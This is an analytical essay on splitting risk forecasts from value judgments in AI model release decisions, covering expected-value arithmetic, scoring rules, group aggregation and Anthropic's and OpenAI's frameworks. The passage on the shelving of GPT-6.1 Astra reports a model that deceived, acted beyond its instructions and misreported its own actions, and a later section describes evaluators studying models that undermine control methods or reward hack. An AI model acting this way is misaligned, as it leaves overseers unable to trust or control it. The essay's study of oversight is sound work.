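# Separating value judgments from factual forecasts in AI deployment decisions

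## What it means to separate values from forecasts in a release decision

A deployment decision is the choice of what to do with a trained AI model. The usual options are to release it to everyone, release it with restrictions, use it only inside the company that trained it, or hold it back. Restrictions can limit who gets access or what the model will do for them.

Companies do use the options between the extremes. In June 2026 OpenAI planned to give GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, at the Trump administration's request, according to SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026). A month later OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model in limited internal use that failed in ways the pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. Keeping a model in-house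 therefore still carries some risk, though it can also reveal problems that tests miss.

Whoever makes a release decision has to judge how likely each outcome is under each option and how much each outcome matters. Usually the same people do both. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers both how the company evaluates risks and how it decides on deployment, with the aim that benefits exceed costs. In a fact-value split, one body forecasts the outcomes and another judges how good or bad they would be. A panel of specialists might estimate the chance of a serious incident, while a board, a regulator or an electorate judges how harmful it would be. The most ambitious version is futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal that voters choose a measure of welfare and betting markets determine the policies.

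### Multiplying probabilities by stakes

The standard way to put the two judgments together is expected value. For each option, list the possible outcomes, multiply the probability of each by its value, and add up the results:

Expected value of an option = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome if the option is taken × value of the outcome)

The formula selects the option with the highest total. It takes forecasts and values as separate inputs, which is why dividing the work looks feasible.

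Suppose a company can release a model now or hold it for three months to improve its safeguards. Forecasters put the chance of a serious incident at 2% if the company releases now and at 0.5% if it waits. Having the model three months earlier is worth 1 unit, and an incident is a loss of H units. Releasing now is worth 1 − 0.02H, and holding is worth −0.005H. Releasing now is therefore better when 0.015H is less than 1, or when H is below about 67.

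Suppose two directors both accept the forecasts, but one thinks an incident would be 50 times as bad as the delay and the other thinks it would be 100 times as bad. The first favours release and the second favours holding. Further testing of the model will not settle their disagreement about release unless it changes the forecast. If new evidence lowered the chance of an incident after immediate release to 0.8%, the gap in incident risk between the options would shrink to 0.3 percentage points, the limit on H would rise to about 333, and both directors would choose release.

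| Loss from an incident (H) | Forecast of 2%: release / hold | Forecast of 0.8%: release / hold |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 / −0.25: release | 0.6 / −0.25: release |
| 100 | −1 / −0.5: hold | 0.2 / −0.5: release |

The directors still disagree about H by a factor of two, but the disagreement no longer affects the decision. A board that kept its value judgments separate from its forecasts could see this and stop debating H.

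The same calculation can also start from a value of H and give the highest forecast at which release is still the better choice. That forecast is 1.5% when H is 100 and 2.5% when H is 50. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives the general formula for a yes-or-no choice, in which the break-even probability is the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses from a false alarm and a miss. If the loss is 1 for holding back a harmless model and 99 for releasing a harmful one, the break-even probability is 1%.

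### What a 2% forecast means and how to score it

A probability needs a clearly defined event. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the same system can look safe or dangerous depending on whether the event is harm in one interaction or harm in any interaction over a year. If the chance of harm is one in 100 million per conversation, the chance of at least one harm over two million independent conversations is about 2%, the figure in the example.

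We can't tell from a single outcome whether a 2% forecast was right, because the forecast allows for the event happening or not. We can, however, check a long record of forecasts for calibration. Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared 14 months of rain forecasts with the weather at 42 places in the United States. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but when the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, rain fell only 5.5% of the time. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain exceeds 10% would have carried it on all those days, even though rain fell on them less often than their 10% threshold.

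Bickel and Kim suggest that this bias came from how the forecasts were produced. The meteorologists edited a verbal description of the weather, and software then adjusted the probabilities to fit, apparently treating every figure in the "dry" range as much the same. A bias in the numbers is therefore poor evidence that forecasters were being deliberately cautious because they would rather be blamed for a wasted umbrella than for a soaking.

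Calibration is also too easy to achieve on its own. A forecaster who gives the long-run average every day will be calibrated and nearly useless. Scoring rules deal with this by grading each forecast against what happened. The best known is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. (Brier's original version gives twice this figure, as *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes.)

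The 2% forecast for immediate release receives a penalty of 0.02 squared, or 0.0004, if no incident follows, and 0.98 squared, or 0.9604, if one does. A forecaster who believes 2% can expect an average penalty of 0.0196. Stating 10% instead would raise the expected penalty to 0.026, and stating zero would raise it to 0.02, so the forecaster does best by stating 2%. A rule with this property is called a strictly proper scoring rule, which *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) defines as one under which the true probability is the only forecast that minimizes the expected penalty. A penalty equal to the plain difference, without squaring, would not qualify, because the same forecaster would do best by stating zero.

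The score suits a fact-value split because it doesn't include H. The forecaster gets the same score whether the board thinks an incident is 50 or 100 times as bad as a delay.

The Brier score works less well for rare events, though. A forecaster who believes 2% and reports 0.8% raises the expected Brier penalty by only 0.000144, but in the example that change moves the more cautious director from holding to releasing. *PredictaBoard* (2025) gives the score of someone who always states the average frequency q as q(1 − q), which is close to zero when q is, so good and bad forecasters of rare incidents both get excellent scores for a long time.

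### Why give the two jobs to different people

One reason to separate values from forecasts is accountability. Experts on how a model behaves have no special standing to decide how many months of benefit would outweigh an incident. That decision belongs to the people who will live with the result, or to officials who answer to them. Hanson said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that democracy aggregates both values and information, but does a poor job with information. He would replace only the part that handles information.

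The other half of that argument is about accuracy. In *Futarchy*, Hanson argues that governments often adopt policies that informed people already had good reason to reject. He prefers a market that anyone who thinks the price is wrong can enter over putting experts in power, because experts in power might serve themselves and would soon no longer be the people who knew most. He thinks giving them an official advisory role risks similar problems.

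A forecast with no values in it is also useful to more people. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) proves that every farmer does at least as well with calibrated probabilities as with a flat prediction of rain or no rain, because each can apply a different threshold. Gans shows that building values into a program's training can distort its forecasts. If a program is trained with a common weighted form of the logarithmic score to treat a missed incident as 49 times as serious as a false alarm, it scores best by reporting 50% when its actual estimate is 2%. A user who knows the weights can undo this. But the weighting can also stop the program from learning to distinguish between cases that another user would want to tell apart, and no later correction can restore that distinction.

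Gans's result concerns software and depends on a condition about how weighting affects the value of further information. It applies to committees only by analogy, but the analogy is fair. A panel that rounds its estimates up "to be safe" has made part of the decision for everyone who reads them. Gans also finds that building the values in works better when it takes users too much effort to turn a probability into a choice themselves.

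People can also disguise a value judgment as a forecast. Suppose a board has set H at 100 and one director wants to release. The director could argue openly that incidents are less serious than the board thinks, but it may be easier to argue that the risk is 1.4% rather than 2%. That sounds like a technical point, and the small shift is enough to change the outcome of the vote.

People sometimes state preferences as facts. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013) asked Americans factual questions that Democrats and Republicans tend to answer differently, such as how the economy had done under a particular president, in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*. Small payments for correct answers shrank the gap between the parties by about 55% in one experiment and 60% in the other. When the second experiment also paid people for admitting that they did not know, the gap was about 80%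 smaller than without payment, which suggests that much of the apparent disagreement about facts was an expression of party loyalty.

This is decent evidence that rewarding accuracy draws out more honest answers, but it comes from survey questions with known answers, where respondents had little at stake. In Bullock and colleagues' model, people drop the partisan answer only when the reward for accuracy outweighs the pleasure of giving it. A forecaster who owns shares in the company has far more at stake, so the reward would have to be correspondingly larger.

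Hammond, Harvey and Hastie, in *Making Better Use of Scientific Knowledge* (1992), add that failing to separate fact from value wastes knowledge and causes unnecessary disputes. For example, if the two directors argued only about whether to release, they might never find out that they agreed on the forecast.

### Five premises

The case for a split rests on five premises, and it can fail at any of them.

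1. What is wanted can be stated in advance. Somebody has to commit to a value of H, or to an outcome measure: a quantity fixed beforehand and scored afterwards that stands for what people want. For whole nations Hanson thinks this is manageable, since gross domestic product may be good enough and legislators could add health, leisure, inequality and the environment. AI releases have no measure with that standing.

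2. Forecasts can be made without value judgments. The long American practice of separating risk assessment from risk management assumes the same thing. Yet before anyone can estimate the chance of a "serious" incident, somebody must say what counts as serious, and somebody must decide how much evidence justifies moving from 2% to 0.8%.

3. Conditional forecasts show what each option would cause. A conditional forecast is the probability of an outcome given that a certain decision is taken. The board needs the causal effect, the difference that the decision itself makes. If a company releases only those models that pass its private tests, incidents may be rare after release because of the tests, and the low figure says little about what would happen if it released an untested model. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) blames the neglect of forecasts by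 decision makers partly on their failure to show how decisions affect outcomes.

4. The forecasting institution is accurate, and hard to corrupt, on questions of this kind. The weather study had 169,163 forecasts to check and still found large errors at the low end. Major AI releases are few and the worst outcomes are rare or have never happened. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* counts the use of AI to create a bioweapon among the events that are especially difficult to quantify. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* goes further and advises decision makers to prepare for a range of scenarios instead of optimizing around a point estimate, which is exactly what the sum with H does.

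5. Combining the two halves yields the decision. With one forecast and one value of H this is arithmetic. Boards and electorates, however, contain many people who differ on both.

An early result challenged that last premise, which seems the least controversial. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, studied groups that combine their members' beliefs in one procedure and their values in another. They required the group to adopt any belief all its members share, and never to choose an option when everyone would prefer another. A group can meet both requirements only by taking its beliefs from a single member.

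Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, reply that following unanimous preferences is too strong a requirement. In their example, two gentlemen agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, and each is at least 85% sure of winning, so both prefer to fight. They cannot both be right about their chances, so their agreement gives no one else a reason to endorse the duel.

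Boards can agree in the same way. Suppose one director puts the chance of an incident after immediate release at 0.8% and H at 300, another puts them at 3% and 30, and both accept 0.5% for holding. Both directors favour release. If the board averages their forecasts and their values, it gets a 1.9% risk and an H of 165. Releasing then adds 2.3 units of expected loss for a benefit of 1, so holding is the better choice on the averaged figures.

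Gilboa and colleagues argue that society should defer to unanimity only where people also agree on the probabilities. This weaker condition removes the impossibility, and it requires society's beliefs to be a weighted combination of individual beliefs and its values a weighted combination of individual values. In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) also requires the group to revise its beliefs correctly as evidence arrives. He finds that the group should then combine values by weighted sums but probabilities geometrically, by multiplying them and rescaling. Giving the two directors equal weights under this method produces a risk of about 1.6%, and the decision is still to hold.

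The theory lends some support to separating values from forecasts, since both results pool beliefs and values separately. It does not settle how much weight each person's forecasts should get. A board that adopts the method also has to accept that the method will sometimes overrule a choice that every member prefers.

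## How AI companies make release decisions now

At Anthropic and OpenAI, the people who estimate a model's risk also help decide whether that risk is worth taking. Neither company separates factual forecasts from value judgments, but we can find where both enter deployment decisions because the companies publish their rules for making them.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the company's policy on catastrophic risk, make the release decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, have input in some cases. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders makes a recommendation, which top leadership accepts or rejects.

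| Step | Type of judgment | Who makes it at Anthropic | Who makes it at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose which harms to look for | Mostly value | In-house experts, under a policy the board approves | Staff propose threats; the advisory group approves them |
| Find out what the model can do | Factual | In-house experts | Staff run tests; the advisory group interprets them |
| Estimate the risk left after safeguards | Forecast | In-house experts | Staff and the advisory group |
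| Decide whether that risk is acceptable | Value | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and the Trust | The advisory group recommends; leadership decides |

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on July 8, 2026. Under this voluntary policy, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly available models and some that only staff can use.

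The report starts with factual material: which threats Anthropic looked at and why, what its tests found, and how well its safeguards work. Anthropic then assesses the remaining risk, for each threat and overall. The same document contains a "risk-benefit determination", in which Anthropic explains whether it believes the benefits justify the risks.

In the earlier example, the report would cover both the 2% forecast and the comparison of 0.02H with the benefit of releasing early. Anthropic doesn't have to put a number on either. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) describes the reports as quantifying risk, but the policy commits the company only to giving its reasoning and conclusions. So someone who disagrees with the verdict may not be able to tell whether Anthropic expects fewer incidents than they do or thinks incidents matter less.

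Anthropic also makes value judgments before it reaches a verdict. One part of its policy covers AI that could help a well-funded team develop new chemical or biological weapons, but only weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. No test could show that this is the right place to draw the line. The factual work also involves discretion. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but it admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like.

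Anthropic's own experts write the report, and colleagues comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead. They normally tell the board and the Trust afterwards.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve a decision when a major role is played by a "marginal risk analysis", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risk that other companies' models already pose.

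This argument deserves extra scrutiny because it can lead companies to accept more expected loss together than their releases are worth. Suppose two companies have similar models. Releasing one model raises the chance of a serious incident from zero to 2%, but releasing both raises it only to 2.3%, because criminals could already do with the first model most of what they could do with the second. Suppose also that an incident would cause a loss (H) of 100 units and that each release brings 1 unit of benefit. Neither company should release alone, since that would add 2 units of expected loss for 1 unit of benefit. But if each expects the other to release, its own release adds only 0.3 units of expected loss, so both release. Together they accept 2.3 units of expected loss for 2 units of benefit, even though each made the right choice given its forecast of what the other would do.

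Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing its own risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The company dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The argument for going ahead therefore depends on a forecast of what competitors will do, and Anthropic makes that forecast itself even though it gains from going ahead.

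Anthropic does not have to publish a Risk Report before each release. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis of that model.

Anthropic is required to use an outside reviewer only when a report covers a model that has passed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. The Trust can request a review at other times, and it must approve the choice of reviewers.

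Reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information, how good the reasoning is, and whether the redactions are reasonable. They also say whether they disagree with any key claims and recommend ways to reduce the risk. A reviewer could presumably dispute the claim that the benefits justify the risks, but Anthropic does not ask reviewers to judge this themselves. Reviewers cannot block a release. They receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their comments may arrive after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to move towards having reviewers finish before the board and the Trust consider the report.

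### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses severe harm, which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three areas in which a model's abilities could lead to such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

Before a release, staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group uses the report to decide whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers safeguards. Staff also write a Safeguards Report on how the model could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest changes.

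OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes an advisory group that both assesses the risk remaining after safeguards are in place and advises leadership on whether a model is "safe enough to deploy". The group's test is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Testers might find that a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests. Whether that is sufficient depends on how much harm the other 1% could do and what people would lose while waiting for a better filter.

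OpenAI tells the group to consider the model's abilities, the possible harms, the safeguards, and the risk that other companies' models already create. The list omits the benefits of release. But the group must keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so the drawbacks of delay still influence its advice, even if nobody states how much weight they get. Anthropic's approach is better in this respect because the company has to explain publicly why it thinks the benefits are large enough.

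OpenAI also wrote a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet California and European law. It includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Where to set this threshold is a value judgment, and OpenAI set it far higher in its other framework.

Under these legal rules, OpenAI must write down why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what could make that justification fail. A board that wanted to separate facts from value judgments could build on this document by having one group estimate the risk and another write the justification. At present, OpenAI's own advisory group informs the justification, and outside experts contribute only where the company finds it appropriate.

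OpenAI can also change the rules it applies. Under the 2025 framework, it had to halt development of a model with "Critical" cybersecurity abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company thought its original framework, written largely in December 2023, was obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. The next month, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra would come out soon and that only a group of testers would get its most advanced cybersecurity abilities at first.

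Companies have good reasons to update rules they wrote before such systems existed. But when a company rewrites its rules as its models approach the limits they set, outsiders need to know whether it has learned that the danger is smaller than it thought or has decided to accept more danger.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Wall Street Journal had broken the story earlier that day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. It did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within authorized limits and the other of how it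 reported its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

These are the facts given publicly for the decision, and they do not amount to a forecast of harm. A model that oversteps its instructions more often will probably cause more incidents, but how many more depends on what work people give it and how often monitoring catches the problem.

The value judgments behind the decision are even less clear. OpenAI said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. This leaves open where the bar was, who set it, and how much weight the company gave to what users would lose. The bar doesn't seem to come from the abilities that OpenAI tracks under its 2025 framework, where the company lists deception under an area for further research. OpenAI says there that safeguards on highly capable models must withstand deception, but it gives no level of deception at which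 it would hold a model back.

OpenAI may have expected GPT-6.1 Astra to cause more harm than the company had accepted before. It may also have become less willing to accept the same amount of harm. The public evidence fits both explanations. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* attributed slower releases to stricter requirements. This suggests that OpenAI's standard changed at some point, but not that the change decided this case.

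On the day it confirmed the shelving, OpenAI also proposed a way to make the factual side of such decisions clearer. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's aspiration is for these to be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that engineers use in aviation and nuclear power. A published safety case for GPT-6.1 Astra could have shown what OpenAI expected to happen, but the public would still have needed a separate statement of how much risk OpenAI was prepared to accept.

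### Outside assessors inside the companies

Both companies have begun to let outside assessors work inside them. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks, though METR can't order Anthropic to change, as a bank regulator can with a bank.

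OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). They will look at whether training encourages this behavior, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

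According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its shorter project gives staff six weeks from early December to check how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

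All four projects address only part of the factual half of the decision. They could show that a model deceives people or that a test misses deception. Someone would still have to use those findings to estimate the probability of serious harm, and someone would have to decide whether that probability was acceptable. At OpenAI, the advisory group and leadership are still responsible for both steps.

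An earlier METR project came closer to an independent forecast. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR then wrote its own assessment, and the companies decided which confidential details it could publish. But METR designed the exercise to be periodic and to cover whole companies, whereas a board deciding whether to release a particular model would need a forecast for that model under each option.

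OpenAI's safety assessors can publish their findings, within limits. Transluce has editorial control over its report and takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information, but Transluce can say if this significantly affected its conclusions. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo also has the right to explain how redactions limit its findings, and OpenAI can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI had also asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

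The most important limit is that Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it had assessed GPT-6.1 Astra, it could have reported its findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not to the public. Its public findings will therefore cover only models that OpenAI chose to release. Anyone using them to estimate the risk of OpenAI's models in general could easily be misled, because the models that caused the most concern may be missing.

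NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think OpenAI's programme falls far short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed its project, which could leave Apollo unable to say whether the models can act against users. If so, the project may provide little evidence about the risk either way, and OpenAI should not treat a lack of bad findings as reassurance.

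### Should one body do both jobs?

The companies' documents suggest several reasons for keeping forecasts and value judgments together. The most obvious is speed. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so a four-month assessment like Apollo's would have taken longer than the gap between the two. In-house staff can also suggest a new safeguard as soon as they find a problem, which changes both the forecast and the release decision.

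Confidentiality is another reason. Anthropic withholds trade secrets and details that could help someone cause harm. Even inside the company, it guarantees the full version of a Risk Report only to a group of at least 200 employees. OpenAI notes that fully studying the risk of AI helping to build nuclear weapons requires classified information. An outside panel that saw only the public evidence would probably make worse forecasts.

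A company may also reasonably want control over the forecasts behind its decisions because it has to answer for those decisions. OpenAI, for example, names the parts of the company that are responsible for compliance in California and in Europe. If a company could blame an outside panel whenever a release went wrong, it would be harder to hold anyone to account.

These are good reasons for the company to take part in the forecasting and make the final decision, but weaker reasons for the same people to do both. METR has already used confidential evidence in its assessment, and assessors who work permanently inside a company wouldn't need to start over for each release. A company can also remain responsible for a decision based on someone else's forecast, as it does when it relies on an outside engineer.

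The main objection to this arrangement is that the companies have a conflict of interest. They earn money from releases and fall behind competitors when they wait. When one group controls both the forecast and the value judgments, outsiders may not notice if it skews either one to justify a release.

Anthropic recognizes this problem when it chooses outside reviewers. Neither the reviewers nor anyone above them in their organization can have a financial interest in the company. The employees who write the Risk Report and the chief executive who approves it could not meet that standard.

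The GPT-6.1 Astra case is evidence that a company will sometimes hold back a model despite this conflict. But it is only one case, and the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety tests. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that was safer than the last one but still too dangerous, or one whose test results were ambiguous.

Anthropic thinks the current arrangement should be temporary. In its policy, it says the best long-term approach is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether each case is good enough. Companies would still analyze the risks, but outsiders would judge whether those risks are acceptable. By contrast, the assessors now at OpenAI check some of the facts, while the company decides what is acceptable. Under Anthropic's proposal, the third parties would still have to watch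 for forecasts that make a release look safer than it is.

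## Writing down what is wanted before the forecast is made

Separating values from forecasts requires people to write down what they want before the forecasters start work, in terms clear enough for an outsider to apply. They can choose a single outcome measure, weight several outcomes, or set a risk threshold (a limit on the probability and severity of harm they will accept).

The release example from earlier shows how these differ. The chance of a serious incident is 2% if the company releases its model now and 0.5% if it waits three months. Suppose that having the model three months earlier is worth $1 billion to users, and that an incident would do $50 billion of damage and kill 2,000 people.

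### Three ways to state a goal

*Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson, 2000) describes the best-known outcome measure, GDP+, which applies to whole nations. Elected representatives would define it and oversee its measurement. The simplest version averages the square root of gross domestic product over future years, with later years counting slightly less. Another version adds the square roots of different groups' incomes, which rewards equality. Two groups with incomes of 50 each score 14.1, while groups with incomes of 90 and 10 score 12.6.

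A company's board could use something simpler, such as the model's value to users minus the damage it does, though this leaves out the deaths. An auditor could work out the actual score a year later. On this measure the company should release now, because releasing has an expected score of zero ($1 billion minus 2% of $50 billion), compared with a loss of $0.25 billion if it waits.

Assigning weights to several outcomes would let the company count the deaths too. If each death counts as $10 million, an incident costs $70 billion in total and the company should wait. If each counts as $5 million, the total is $60 billion and it should release. The decision changes at about $8.3 million per death, so two directors who value each death at $10 million and $20 million would both wait and don't need to settle their disagreement.

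With a risk threshold, the board might rule out any release that carries more than a 1% chance of a serious incident. A release above that limit would have to wait, and nobody would have to put a monetary value on a life. But it is harder to check afterwards whether a release met the threshold, because even if a year passes without an incident, the risk could still have been 2% or even 10%.

| Form | What the board fixes in advance | Choice in the example | What an outsider can check later |
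|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome measure | Value to users minus damage | Release | The actual score |
| Weights | The same, minus $10 million per death | Wait | The actual score, including deaths |
| Risk threshold | At most a 1% chance of a serious incident | Wait | Whether the forecast was within the limit and, over many releases, whether forecasts were calibrated |

### The benefit hidden in a risk limit

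The 1% limit seems to be only about harm, but it also contains a judgment about benefits. If early release is worth B and an incident costs H, the break-even forecast from the earlier example, including the 0.5% risk of waiting, is:

Break-even forecast = 0.5% + B / H

With B at $1 billion, this equals 1% only if H is $200 billion. The damage accounts for $50 billion of that, which leaves $150 billion for the 2,000 deaths, or $75 million each. A board that picked 1% because it sounded cautious would have valued each death at that amount without discussing it.

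A fixed limit also gives the wrong answer when the benefit changes. If the next model were worth $5 billion for the same three months, the same values would justify a risk of up to 3%. If it were a minor update worth $100 million, they would justify only 0.55%, yet the board's limit would allow the update at a risk of 0.9%.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that whoever defines a limit should always take benefits into account, even if nobody may weigh them again when applying it. Shipping regulators have done this openly by estimating how much benefit aviation produces for each life lost, with company revenue as the measure of benefit, and applying the same ratio to ships. This would be harder for AI because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific advances.

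Most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries instead. Many accept a one-in-a-million chance per year that a given person will die. They agree much less about large accidents. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable probability ranges from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion. An AI company that wanted to copy an existing limit could therefore find one to suit almost any release.

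Some limits also treat one large accident as worse than many small ones. The Dutch nuclear limit is one in 100,000 per year for an accident with 10 deaths and one in a billion for an accident with 1,000. The larger accident has 100 times as many deaths, but its permitted probability is 10,000 times lower. A board that counted each death as $10 million could not express this preference.

Many industries use two limits to avoid putting all these judgments into one number. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between these limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

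This rule favours safety more than expected value does. If each death counts as $5 million, waiting three months costs $1 billion and avoids $0.9 billion of expected loss, so expected value favours release. Under the rule, a company whose risk fell between the two limits would have to wait, because the cost is not far out of proportion to the benefit.

### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

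AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. Testing what a model can do is easier than estimating how much harm will follow.

A capability threshold is a poor way to state what people want if the aim is to separate values from forecasts, because whoever sets it has to both forecast the harm the capability would lead to and decide how much of that harm to accept. A parliament could reasonably vote on an acceptable chance of a major biological attack, but it would have much more trouble voting on a score in a virology test.

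Koessler and colleagues recommended in 2024 that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. To get from a risk threshold to a capability threshold, a company needs a risk model, which traces the steps from an AI system's abilities to the harm.

For example, suppose the board accepts a 1% chance per year that the model will enable a serious biological attack. Analysts expect 20 groups to seek the model's help and safeguards to stop nine in ten of them. That leaves two groups, so the model would reach the board's limit if it raised each group's chance of success by about half a percentage point. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which the model would do so.

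If better safeguards stopped 99 groups in 100, the company could accept a rise of about five points. If the number of groups doubled, the acceptable rise would halve, even though the AI model had not changed. A company that never revisits its risk model can therefore end up with a capability threshold that no longer matches the risk its board agreed to.

Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for a company to state how much risk is acceptable before it estimates the risk. Doing so lets the company treat cyberattacks and biological attacks consistently, because both can be measured in expected deaths or dollars. It also makes it harder for the company to see an estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable. But a company that cannot move the limit has more reason to lower the estimate, so Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors or asking different people to estimate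 different steps of an attack.

Koessler and colleagues' main reservation is that estimates of AI risk are unreliable, because there are few past incidents to learn from and the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them. They therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. For instance, a company that crosses a threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or commission more tests.

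This is sensible while estimates are poor, but it gives up some of the benefit of writing the threshold down. If a company can exceed its threshold because it distrusts the estimate, outsiders have to judge whether that distrust is genuine.

### What has changed since 2024

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless they took adequate precautions. They could base the thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors.

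In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Their thresholds often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable conditions.

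We shouldn't read too much into the exact percentages. Stelling and colleagues used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which have had decades to develop their methods. They also scored what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. But the finding about vague language doesn't depend much on the scoring, because readers can check whether a framework defines its terms.

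The law may even encourage vagueness. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, and it is easier to show that a company broke a promise to keep a risk below 1% than a promise to keep it "acceptable".

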